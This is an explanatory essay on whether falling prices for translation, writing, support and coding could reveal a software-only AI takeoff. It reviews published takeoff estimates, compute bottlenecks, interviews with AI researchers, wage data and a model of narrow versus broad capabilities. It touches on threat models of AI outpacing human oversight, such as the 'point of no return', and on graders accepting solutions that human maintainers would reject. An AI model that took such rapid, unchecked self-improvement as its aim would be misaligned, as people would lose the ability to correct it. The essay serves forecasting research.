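# AI research skills, traded cognitive services, and whether prices could reveal a software-only takeoff

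## What is a software-only takeoff, and why look for it in the price of cognitive work?

A software-only takeoff is a hypothetical period in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. It is part of a longer debate about "takeoff", the passage from AI that helps people with some tasks to AI far more capable than people, and how long that might take. Some researchers have proposed looking for signs of a takeoff in economic data. One candidate is the price of cognitive work, because translators, programmers and support agents should find it harder to charge what they used to if machines can do the same work. Whether prices would change in time to reveal a takeoff depends on which skills a takeoff needs.

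AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better. A researcher forms an idea, writes training code, runs experiments, reads the results and decides what to try next. In this debate, "software" includes code, model design, training methods, data and "scaffolding", the programs around a model that let it use tools or work through a task in steps. In an AI research feedback loop, better AI speeds up AI R&D, which then produces better AI.

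Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies feed back into their own improvement in some way. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for the stronger case, in which AI progress speeds up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stop growing.

### The case for software alone

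The standard argument that software could do this comes from Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They begin when AI can perform every task in AI R&D. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained the model can then run many copies. They estimate hundreds of thousands of copies for a 2025 system and many millions within a few years. They also estimate that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guess that this many copies working on AI R&D might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

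That is a one-off jump. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how fast the remaining improvements get harder to find, which Eth and Davidson illustrate with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the doublings take two months, then one and a half, then a little over one. If that pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total, but in reality physical limits would stop them at some point.

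Software progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice the work of the last, and slows down if it needs more. Eth and Davidson express this as a number, r, which counts how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress speeds up only if r is above one. When r is below one, progress slows, but the first year's improvement could still be dramatic. At r = 0.7, starting from one doubling a month, software would improve roughly thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

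The evidence on r is thin. The research institute Epoch AI estimated it at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards to a best guess of about 1 to 4, to account for gains that efficiency figures miss, such as better fine-tuning and entirely new capabilities. They then adjust downwards to about 0.5 to 2, a range that straddles the dividing line, because the historical gains all came while computing power was growing and a software-only takeoff would have to happen without that growth. Both adjustments are judgements, and Eth and Davidson claim only that an explosion is "at least decently likely".

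Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, gives a probability of about 60% that a software-only takeoff would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so achieving three years of progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress.

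Davidson and Houlden get these figures by imagining that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace every human researcher at a company. They then repeatedly draw random values for three unknowns: the initial speed-up in software progress (2 to 32 times, median 8), r (0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2), and the room left for improvement before software hits its limits (6 to 16 factors of ten). One input to the speed-up is a survey of five researchers. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. The estimate gives the odds of a fast takeoff once AI has fully automated AI R&D, and doesn't cover when, or whether, that happens.

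Cunningham and colleagues offer a newer calculation of the loop's present state, based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Acceleration sustains itself when a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by more than 1%. This elasticity is the sum of two effects. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and better algorithms make AI more capable and so more useful in research. On their tentative calibration, the elasticity exceeds 1 if one extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a composite score of what AI models can do, raises AI R&D productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. So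 the loop exists and seems to be getting stronger, but does not yet sustain itself. This is compatible with the Forethought estimates, which start from full automation.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection to this is that AI research takes more than thinking. Ideas need testing, tests need computing power, and in a software-only takeoff computing power is fixed by definition, so a million researchers sharing the same chips might achieve little more than a thousand would.

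Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, frame this as a question about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If it is above one, extra thought can make up for missing experiments. If it is below one, the supply of chips limits useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require discoveries to lead to further discoveries so strongly that human researchers alone would have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

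They estimated the elasticity from the staffing and computing choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw computing power as the input, the estimate was 2.58, which implies that cognitive work and computing power are good substitutes. When they instead counted the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the scale of its largest models, the estimate was about zero, which implies that extra cognitive work would add nothing without extra experiments. Each estimate rests on only 27 observations. For lack of data, they also assumed that every laboratory's research computing was a constant third of its training computing, and they concede that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

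The two answers disagree about how large experiments must be. Eth and Davidson reply to the objection by arguing that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. This argument works if small experiments are informative, but not if researchers must test near the frontier, because better algorithms also enlarge the models worth testing. In favour of small experiments, Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Nobody has settled whether that carries over to discovering new methods, as opposed to scaling known ones.

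### Why look at prices

Outsiders would struggle to observe the loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would need from AI companies. They found no public data on one of these, the computing power that laboratories use to run AI models for research.

Prices are easier to obtain. Suppose an agency pays a translator ten cents a word, and an AI model starts to deliver text of the same quality for one cent. The translator has to cut her rate, move to work the model does badly, or lose the order. The same should hold for other traded cognitive services, meaning mental work sold outside the AI laboratories, such as writing, customer support and routine coding. A cognitive-service price index, a weighted average of what buyers pay for human work across many such services, would then fall as AI became able to substitute for people, and tracking it would not require any laboratory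 to disclose anything.

The first step of the inference is from cheap translation to capable AI, and the second is from capable AI to AI that can do research. The second step is the disputed one, and people were disputing a version of it before language models had much commercial use.

### Christiano, Kokotajlo and the fork

The earlier version concerned economic growth. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that before anybody builds a powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Output would then grow by about 19% a year over those four years before any year of 100% growth, compared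 with roughly 3% a year today. Many people adopted this pattern as the definition of a "slow" takeoff. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Kokotajlo replied in December 2020, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argues that growth and the point of no return both result from AI capabilities, but each depends on its own set of capabilities and follows them after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together therefore has to show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays similar. He describes scenarios in which they arrive at different times. The first very capable systems may be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, yet cheap enough for one decisive use. Or rival powers might hoard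 AI research, so that most of the best research is never for sale. As a historical parallel, he notes that European empires dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth picked up only around 1850.

In an aside he sums this up as two cases, and economic growth is a poor guide to the danger in both. If the strategically relevant skills arrive together, AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything, and the takeoff happens faster than economic data can show it. If they arrive separately, growth depends on one set of skills and the danger on another, and the first set may come before or after the second.

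The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because each branch assumes something about timing. Skills can improve together but slowly. If AI gradually got better at everything over ten years, buyers would have ample time to notice, and the economic data would be informative because the skills moved together. The first branch therefore requires AI to improve quickly compared with the time it takes to build and sell products. Christiano disputes this. In a later note on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forum version of the essay, Kokotajlo reports Christiano's answer that AI products will have such short development cycles that firms can deploy them, and speed up the economy, months or years before much better versions exist. Kokotajlo found the point helpful but was not persuaded. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a reason to side with Kokotajlo. While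 AI is a small part of the economy, even rapid growth in that part hardly affects the total, so output may change little until AI is close to transformative.

The second branch depends on which skills come first. If the dangerous skills do, economic data come too late to help, but if the commercial skills do, the data provide a warning, perhaps a very early one, which still has some use. Kokotajlo claims that uncertainty about the order is enough to make growth a noisy measure. He does not claim to know the order, so his conclusion is weaker but easier to defend.

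Prices escape part of his criticism. He reckons that faster world growth would require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks, whereas the rate for translation can fall as soon as AI can translate. But a price index inherits the problem of mismatched skills in full. Applied to the research loop, which was only one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the argument runs as follows:

1. The AI research feedback loop needs particular skills, those of machine-learning research and engineering.
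2. Those skills are scarce among traded cognitive services. Laboratories mostly employ their researchers and keep what they produce. A comparison of AI research with the work that markets trade tests both this premise and the first.
3. AI can gain the research skills before the skills that people commonly sell, or without them. Two later questions test this: whether AI research could accelerate while commercially useful skills do not, and whether the two sets of skills have in fact risen together in tested AI systems.
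4. Therefore the loop could run while broad prices stay where they are. The test here is how better AI passes into prices, what prices have done so far, whether they registered the automation that laboratories report, and which of them would respond to a research loop at all.

The argument depends most on the third premise, and saying that AI could master research "before" other cognitive work is different from saying it could do so "without" mastering that work. Davidson's earlier model, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, supports the weaker claim, "before". He expects that by the time AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, it could automate more than 20% of AI R&D. That puts research ahead by an unstated margin and leaves room for a good deal of ordinary automation along the way. A lead of a few months would matter little for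 an index that takes longer than that to move. The stronger claim, that AI could master research and remain a poor substitute for the people who write, translate and answer customers, is open to doubt because research itself involves reading, writing, planning and judging other people's work. It may be hard to build a system that does all of this well but everything else badly.

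## How far does AI research overlap with the cognitive work that markets trade?

Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks. For the United States, they tend to take the tasks from O\*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 occupations that lists the tasks and skills each one involves. O\*NET's own review of 19 major studies of AI and work found that most rely heavily on its data.

The catalogue is little help with AI research. Its closest occupation is "computer and information research scientist", and the first of that occupation's 15 tasks is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost anything an AI engineer might do. The Greater Washington Partnership's careers guide, *Explore by Occupations*, reproduces two more tasks that a warehouse manager would also do, namely scheduling tasks to meet priorities and meeting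 managers and vendors to resolve problems.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, which the website Envisioning gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Under Run, for example, watching a training run for trouble and keeping large clusters of chips healthy are separate tasks. The compilers rate each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). They call the list a first attempt and the ratings quite subjective.

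### What AI researchers do

An earlier Epoch AI study, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), is better on how researchers spend their time. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Four had helped develop large language models at frontier laboratories or leading open-source projects. The interviews took place before coding agents became capable, so the time spent on each task has probably changed, but the kinds of work should still be recognisable.

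A project starts with the choice of a question. Six of the eight interviewees stressed how much depends on this choice, though it takes up little dedicated time. The researcher then turns a hunch into an experiment whose possible outcomes would favour one explanation over another. Next, the researcher writes the code. The first version may contain a new model design or dataset, and it rarely works at once. One interviewee expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method.

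Making existing code run faster or use less memory is a separate skill. It can involve writing low-level instructions for chips in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. One interviewee described reverse-engineering a chip's design to write better CUDA code. Running an experiment is easy at small scale, but on a large cluster somebody has to book machines, submit jobs, watch for faults and restart whatever fails. Another interviewee painstakingly kept a spreadsheet for this. Then somebody has to interpret the results and work out whether the idea or the code failed, which often sends the researcher back to an earlier step. The laboratory also has to allocate its computing power, because it can't run every experiment its staff propose.

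All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One said, "Most positions in AI nowadays are a combination of research and engineering". Senior people did less of it themselves, mainly because they managed the people who did.

### Research beside traded work

The table compares these tasks with four services that people commonly sell. The lengths are rough orders of magnitude, and "buyers" means anyone who pays for the work, by wage or by fee.

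| Work | Knowledge needed | Typical length | Ease of checking | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing research questions | Earlier work, including unpublished failures | Little dedicated time, with effects lasting months | Hard until the project ends | AI laboratories, universities |
| Designing experiments | Machine-learning methods and statistics | Hours to days | Hard; flaws may surface only in the results | AI laboratories, universities, some other firms |
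| Writing and debugging training code | Programming and machine-learning methods | Hours to weeks | Easy if the code crashes, hard if it runs and gives wrong results | AI laboratories and many technology firms |
| Optimising low-level chip code | The chip's design and memory | Days to weeks | Speed is easy to measure; correctness takes more tests | AI laboratories, chip makers, a few other firms |
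| Running large jobs | Clusters, networks and scheduling software | Days to months of monitoring | Mixed; a stopped run is obvious, a slowly worsening one is not | AI laboratories, cloud companies |
| Interpreting results | The hypothesis, the code and earlier runs | Hours to days | Hard; may need another experiment | AI laboratories, universities |
| Allocating compute | The promise and cost of competing projects | Recurring decisions | Very hard; nobody sees what the rejected runs would have found | AI laboratories |
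| Copywriting | The product and its audience | Hours | Easy to read, harder to tell whether it sells | Businesses of all kinds, agencies |
| Translation | Two languages and the subject | Hours to days | Hard for a buyer who reads only one of the languages | Publishers, agencies, companies, governments |
| Customer support | The product and company policy | Minutes | Fairly easy; the customer often reports back | Retailers, banks, telephone companies |
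| Routine coding | Common languages and tools | Hours to days | Fairly easy; tests and users catch many errors | Firms in almost every industry |

The work that markets trade differs from the work that laboratories keep in-house more in the knowledge it requires than in how easy it is to check. Ease of checking doesn't separate the two groups in the table, since the buyer of a translation may be unable to judge it at all, while a laboratory can check a faster piece of chip code by timing it. A new support agent can learn most of the job from a manual, but a researcher needs to know which ideas the laboratory tried last year and why they failed, and very little of that is public. One of Owen's interviewees made the related point that much of the work on large clusters is fixing problems that a typical research paper would never mention.

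This matters for AI as well as for outsiders, because language models learn largely from published text. But a laboratory can also train on its own code and experiment records, which may contain plenty of knowledge that is scarce in the open market.

### One project from idea to result

Suppose a researcher wants a language model to handle long documents with less computing power. The model relates the words of a document to one another through a mechanism called attention, and the computation this takes grows steeply with the document's length. "Sparse" attention reduces it by skipping many of the comparisons between words. Owen used a task of this kind in his interviews: replacing the attention in an existing model with a sparse version, training the model a little further and measuring how well it performs. A whole project built around that task might go as follows.

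1. The researcher decides that long documents deserve the next few months and that sparse attention is the most promising approach. A laboratory could pay a professor for advice, but the decision depends on what its other teams are doing, so it stays in-house.
2. She reads the earlier work. A graduate student could summarise it for a fee.
3. She settles what would count as success, say the same accuracy at half the cost, and picks the smallest model on which the answer would mean anything. A consultant could help with this, at the price of learning the laboratory's plans.
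4. She writes the new attention code and fits it into the existing model. A contractor with machine-learning experience could do this from a clear description.
5. The code crashes, and she fixes it. The same contractor could do that too.
6. She rewrites the slowest part so that it runs well on the laboratory's chips. Specialists could do this under contract, though they are few.
7. She runs the experiment on the cluster and watches it. A cloud company could supply the machines and some of the support, but whoever runs the job needs access to the model and the data.
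8. The new model is cheaper but does worse than expected on some tests. The idea may be bad, the code may contain an error that never causes a crash, or the model may be too small for the benefit to appear. An outsider who knew only the specification would struggle to say which.
9. She asks for a run fifty times as large, and her managers weigh the request against other projects. Nobody outside can do this for them.

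The steps that a contractor could take over are mostly in the middle of a research project. They account for a large share of the hours but a smaller share of the decisions. They also tend to be the steps that Owen's interviewees expected AI to automate first. All eight thought that automation over the following five years would concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and would largely leave people to form hypotheses and analyze results. Work is easier to hand over to a contractor or an AI when it has a clear specification and a visible result.

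A laboratory might still prefer to do the middle steps in-house. One interviewee in Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) asked whether an AI agent's report that a new method failed would mean that the method is bad or that the agent made a mistake. The same doubt applies to a contractor's report. Another interviewee argued that writing the code yourself is part of doing good research on something new, because you see every choice you made and can revisit it when something goes wrong. So even where the skills overlap, the outside market for this work may be thin.

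### How many people do each kind of work

The latest official figures for the United States come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) and are for May 2025. The number of customer-service jobs is from Wagedex's *The Largest-Employment US Occupations and What They Pay (2026)*, which republishes the same survey. The last column is the number of jobs multiplied by mean pay.

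| Occupation | Jobs | Mean annual pay | Approximate wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 37,200 | $153,930 | $5.7 billion |
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | $250 billion |
| Customer-service representatives | 2,595,750 | $46,590 | $121 billion |
| Writers and authors | 47,940 | $86,090 | $4.1 billion |
| Interpreters and translators | 52,060 | $66,360 | $3.5 billion |

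About one worker in 4,000 is a computer and information research scientist. For each one, there are 45 software developers and 70 customer-service representatives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Research Scientists* lists a master's degree as the typical entry-level education and projects that employment will grow by 20% between 2024 and 2034.

These figures don't separately count the research staff of the frontier laboratories, because the survey sorts people by occupation and has no occupation specific to those who build leading AI models. The research-scientist category covers every branch of computing, so it includes many people who don't work on AI. It may also miss many who do, because an employer could reasonably report a research engineer as a software developer or a data scientist. The number of AI researchers could therefore be higher or lower than 37,200.

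The pay data also have gaps. Half of research scientists earn less than $140,300, and a tenth earn more than $230,630, according to Wagedex. The survey leaves out some kinds of bonus, so it may understate what laboratories pay, and its figures are no guide to the packages offered to a few leading researchers. For writers and translators, the main weakness is that the survey excludes the self-employed, because a price index should track freelancers' rates.

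The differences in size are large enough to hold despite these faults. In an index of the four traded occupations weighted by wage bill, software development would make up about two-thirds of the total, and writing and translation together would make up 2%.

### Software engineering is on both sides

Those weights favour the main objection to the idea that research skills and market skills are far apart. Software engineering is a large part of AI research and among the most widely bought kinds of mental work. If AI learns to do it, AI should become more useful for both research and paid work.

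The interviews give some idea of how large the overlap is. Owen asked interviewees how much time they would save if AI could carry out well-defined experiments such as the sparse-attention task. One said 60%. Another, who had found the example simple, said hours or days in a project of several months. A third guessed that debugging took about 70% of coding time. These are off-the-cuff estimates from people with different jobs, but six of the eight thought that AI able to pass such tests would automate a substantial part of AI R&D.

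If engineering takes a share *s* of a researcher's hours and AI reduces that time to zero, the researcher can finish 1/(1 − *s*) times as many projects. That is twice as many if the share is 50%, and a little over three times as many if it is 70%. Engineering would have to take up seven-eighths of the hours for the gain to match the median initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which is eightfold.

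This calculation is crude because people would change how they work. If engineering took almost no time, a researcher could try ten variants of an idea instead of choosing one, so easier coding can make up for some missing judgement. But the ten variants would need ten experiments on the same fixed stock of chips. Automating the parts of AI research that markets trade widely can probably speed up research a lot. For the research loop to run without people, AI also has to take over the parts that markets hardly trade.

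In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, also distinguishes engineering from having original ideas. He concludes from public information that everything needed to automate the engineering behind today's AI systems is in place. He expects that, if current trends continue, models may also become creative enough to replace human researchers in generating original ideas. Observers disagree about how strongly the first claim supports the second. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025 and found that some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

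Research coding also differs from routine commercial coding. A small business that pays for a booking form soon finds out if it doesn't work, but training code can run without crashing and still produce a worse model than it should. One interviewee said that AI would be far more useful if it could find such errors. Epoch AI describes a harder version of the job, in which someone coordinates five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear test of success. An AI system that could do all that could presumably build a booking form, but plenty of systems that can build the form couldn't handle the research code. Progress in research engineering should therefore carry over to routine coding more than the other way round, so it is hard to believe that AI could take over AI research without affecting any of the market for cognitive work.

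The overlap between AI research and software engineering gives no reason to expect AI systems that get better at research to also get better at writing, translation and customer support. If they do, it must be because research requires skills more general than coding.

### Does research need ordinary skills as well?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that fully automating research requires such a wide range of abilities that AI will have automated a large share of ordinary jobs first. They say research looks like abstract reasoning, but most of it also depends on keeping track of a long project, using software and equipment, and working with other people.

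As an example, they took 14 medical scientist tasks from O\*NET and guessed which ones AI could do by abstract reasoning alone, which they define to include coding, proving theorems and writing reports. Six qualified, and only one of those was among the five most important. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need only reasoning, complex computer use, or physical presence. They concluded that much research involves handling physical things or acting independently over many steps.

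In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that automating AI research would be enough to set off a rapid acceleration, even if AI had not automated the whole economy.

The medical example does little to weaken this claim. Unlike medical scientists, AI researchers don't handle toxic materials or prepare tissue samples, and almost everything in the sparse-attention project happens on a computer. Without the physical work, Erdil and Barnett's case rests on planning, persistence, coordination and the use of ordinary software.

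Owen's interviews suggest that AI research and other office work require some of the same abilities. His interviewees said the obstacles to automating AI research were reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. The first three would be useful in almost any office. Six of the eight also mentioned communication, mostly informal talk with colleagues on the same project. A system that could manage a research project for three months, notice that it had gone wrong and explain why would have many of the skills needed to run a marketing campaign or handle a difficult insurance claim.

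Automating AI research might not require automating everything human researchers do. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not have to write memos summarising their findings if they can pass information to each other another way. Much of the persuading, scheduling and reporting in a laboratory exists because people work there. Erdil and Barnett count the skills of human researchers, but the research itself may require fewer.

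The two positions also conflict less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner claims that automating AI research would be enough to cause an acceleration, while Erdil and Barnett's argument about skills is about what AI will be able to do first. Somebody could accept both and expect that any system capable of automating AI research would arrive after AI had learned most ordinary desk work, in which case traders would have plenty of warning.

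Erdil and Barnett also dispute the sufficiency claim, on the separate ground that research needs experiments. They note that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If thought and experiments were no easier to substitute for each other, a software-only takeoff would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. They know of no good estimate for AI research, and Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates fall on either side of 0.7.

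Erdil and Barnett assume that AI companies will automate ordinary work first, since firms spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. The forum essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues instead that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research first and values other work mainly as a way to raise money. It says this is why coding agents were practically the only competent agents by that point in 2025. This claim about what companies want is sweeping, but it exposes a gap in the argument from breadth. How soon a job is automated depends on the effort put into automating it as well as on the number of skills it requires. A job with many demanding parts could still be automated early if the people building AI knew it better than any other job and worked on automating little else.

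## Can AI research accelerate while commercially useful skills do not?

AI may improve faster at one kind of work than another, even if the two share many skills. Each new AI model might be much better at research and only slightly better at answering customers. In a small model of this possibility, Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, and broad capabilities, which produce economic value across many kinds of work. Higher algorithmic efficiency raises both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into research.

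Suppose a laboratory discovers a cheaper way to train models, and its next model is better at finding training methods and somewhat better at handling insurance claims. The improved research skill helps the laboratory find the next training method, while the improved claims handling earns money but does not improve the algorithms if the stock of chips is fixed.

### The conditions for acceleration

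Efficiency accelerates, as explained earlier, when a 1% rise in it raises the flow of new improvements by more than 1%. One effect behind that response is self-feedback, from past discoveries to new ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors this elasticity is well below one, so steady growth there takes more and more research effort. The other effect is the narrow loop, in which higher efficiency makes AI better at research and better AI finds more improvements. Its strength is the product of the elasticities of those two steps. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises narrow capabilities by 1.5%, and each 1% rise in narrow capabilities raises the flow of improvements by 0.6%, then the loop contributes 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Efficiency accelerates if

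self-feedback + narrow loop > 1.

Broad capabilities don't appear in this condition. In the model, efficiency could accelerate even if AI were useless outside the laboratory.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on the pass-through, which is the percentage by which they rise when efficiency rises by 1%. They grow at the growth rate of efficiency multiplied by the pass-through. If the pass-through shrinks fast enough, broad capabilities slow down while efficiency speeds up. The "superelasticity" measures this shrinkage: it is the percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1%. Broad capabilities accelerate if

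self-feedback + narrow loop + superelasticity > 1.

### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, self-feedback is 0.2 and the narrow loop is 0.9. They add up to 1.1, so efficiency accelerates. Adding a superelasticity of −0.3 lowers the sum to 0.8, so broad capabilities do not accelerate.

The table follows this example over time, with the added assumptions that efficiency initially triples every year, the pass-through starts at one, and the three terms stay constant.

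| Years elapsed | Efficiency (start = 1) | Yearly growth in efficiency | Pass-through | Broad capabilities (start = 1) | Yearly growth in broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3-fold | 1 | 1 | 3-fold |
| 2.7 | 32 | 4.7-fold | 0.35 | 8.6 | 1.7-fold |
| 4.6 | 1,024 | 9-fold | 0.13 | 18 | 1.3-fold |

After 4.6 years, efficiency is growing ninefold a year, while the growth of broad capabilities has slowed from threefold a year to about 30%. Broad capabilities have still risen 18-fold by then, with about half of that rise in the first 2.7 years, and they would eventually level off at about 28 times their starting level. Cunningham and colleagues suggest defining broad capabilities by the economic value they produce. On that definition, buyers and sellers of cognitive work would almost certainly notice an 18-fold rise. The model shows that commercially useful skills can fail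 to accelerate during a software-only takeoff, which is a much weaker result than showing that they can stop improving.

The example also needs the pass-through to weaken for broad capabilities alone. If the effect of efficiency on narrow capabilities weakened at the same rate, the narrow loop would shrink from 0.9 to 0.8 by the time efficiency had risen by about half, and efficiency would stop accelerating too. A shortage of computing power might weaken both effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. If so, new algorithms might do little for any skill while the stock of chips stayed fixed, which would end the takeoff. For research to accelerate while commercial skills don't, something has to hold back only the commercial skills.

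Nobody has measured the superelasticity of broad capabilities. For a simpler model with only one kind of capability, Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity is close to zero, because scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index have risen by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. But a composite score could rise steadily even if research skills were improving faster than other skills.

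The superelasticity could also be positive. A support system that makes a serious mistake in one of every ten conversations needs a person watching it, but it may not if the rate falls to one in a thousand, so a modest technical gain could greatly increase its value. Broad capabilities could then accelerate even if efficiency did not. When self-feedback and the narrow loop add up to 0.9, a superelasticity of 0.2 would be enough for this to happen.

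### Growth spurts

The acceleration in efficiency might not last either. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, and that this will make progress come in spurts.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost $50 each, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves the cost of that process three times, the total cost falls from $100 to $75, then $62.50, then $56.25. The total can never fall below $50, so overall efficiency can at most double. At the start, a 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After three halvings, it raises it by only about 0.1%, so the feedback loop is much weaker. Progress picks up again only if AI starts to improve the other process.

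A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If a piece of low-level chip code already runs at half the speed the chip allows, nobody can more than double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of ten or a hundred, and may still improve much more.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a trained model cheaper to run or getting it to use more of the abilities it already has. They expect smaller gains in designing new models, where checking takes more. The easy improvements might mainly produce AI that scores better on tests of AI research. Agents could then keep making measurable progress on algorithms without finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. They find this plausible but have not yet built a model that combines spurts with the division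 between narrow and broad capabilities.

Two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham, discuss the paper in a note for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including skills specific to R&D and skills specific to certain algorithms. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

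### What could hold back commercial skills alone?

One possible reason AI research could accelerate while commercially useful skills do not is that its results can be checked automatically. A computer can time a piece of code or measure a model's error rate without human help, and a laboratory can use the results to train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to favour tasks of this kind, and point out that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. More conventional training might take AI past human ability at optimising algorithms but not in practical fields where data are scarce.

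But the comparison of tasks showed that ease of checking does not separate AI research from traded cognitive services. Cunningham and colleagues call their division a strong simplification, and they expect an acceleration in easily checked tasks to include coding in general and many parts of mathematics. It would therefore reach software development, which has by far the largest wage bill of the traded occupations compared earlier. It might leave out some of the judgement needed for the research loop to run without people.

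AI may also improve faster at research because quick experiments let it learn from more attempts. A researcher can train a small model and see the result the same day, while a marketing team may wait months to learn whether a campaign worked, and even then a rival's price cut might explain the sales. Slow feedback would hold back skills such as marketing and management. It is less likely to hold back customer support, where feedback usually comes quickly. Some research feedback is slow too, since the largest training runs take months.

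Laboratories also hold more data about their own work than about anybody else's. An insurer's records of disputed claims belong to the insurer.

### The argument from missing practice data

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, turns the point about data into a general argument that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. His argument runs as follows:

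1. AI systems become good at what they practise.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most kinds of work.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. AI researchers in a data centre cannot make up the missing data through simulation.
5. AI will therefore have to learn most work by doing it in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

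Reed supports the first step by noting that AI companies now add skills almost one at a time. Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI, says one engineer spends a week designing each exercise to fix one failure seen in a leading model. Reed has seen no convincing evidence that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, improves skills far removed from the ones it trains.

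The second step depends on the difference between describing work and doing it. Programmers have put a lot of finished code online, so a model that learns to predict that code is learning to do the job. Reed says that for most other jobs, the internet holds advice and commentary. He compares this to training AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games.

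He gives two reasons for the fourth step. The first is that the AI researchers could not tell whether a simulation was making their models better at the real task. For example, he says human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems. The second is that some of the data does not exist until people make choices, since nobody knows whether customers want a product until they can buy it.

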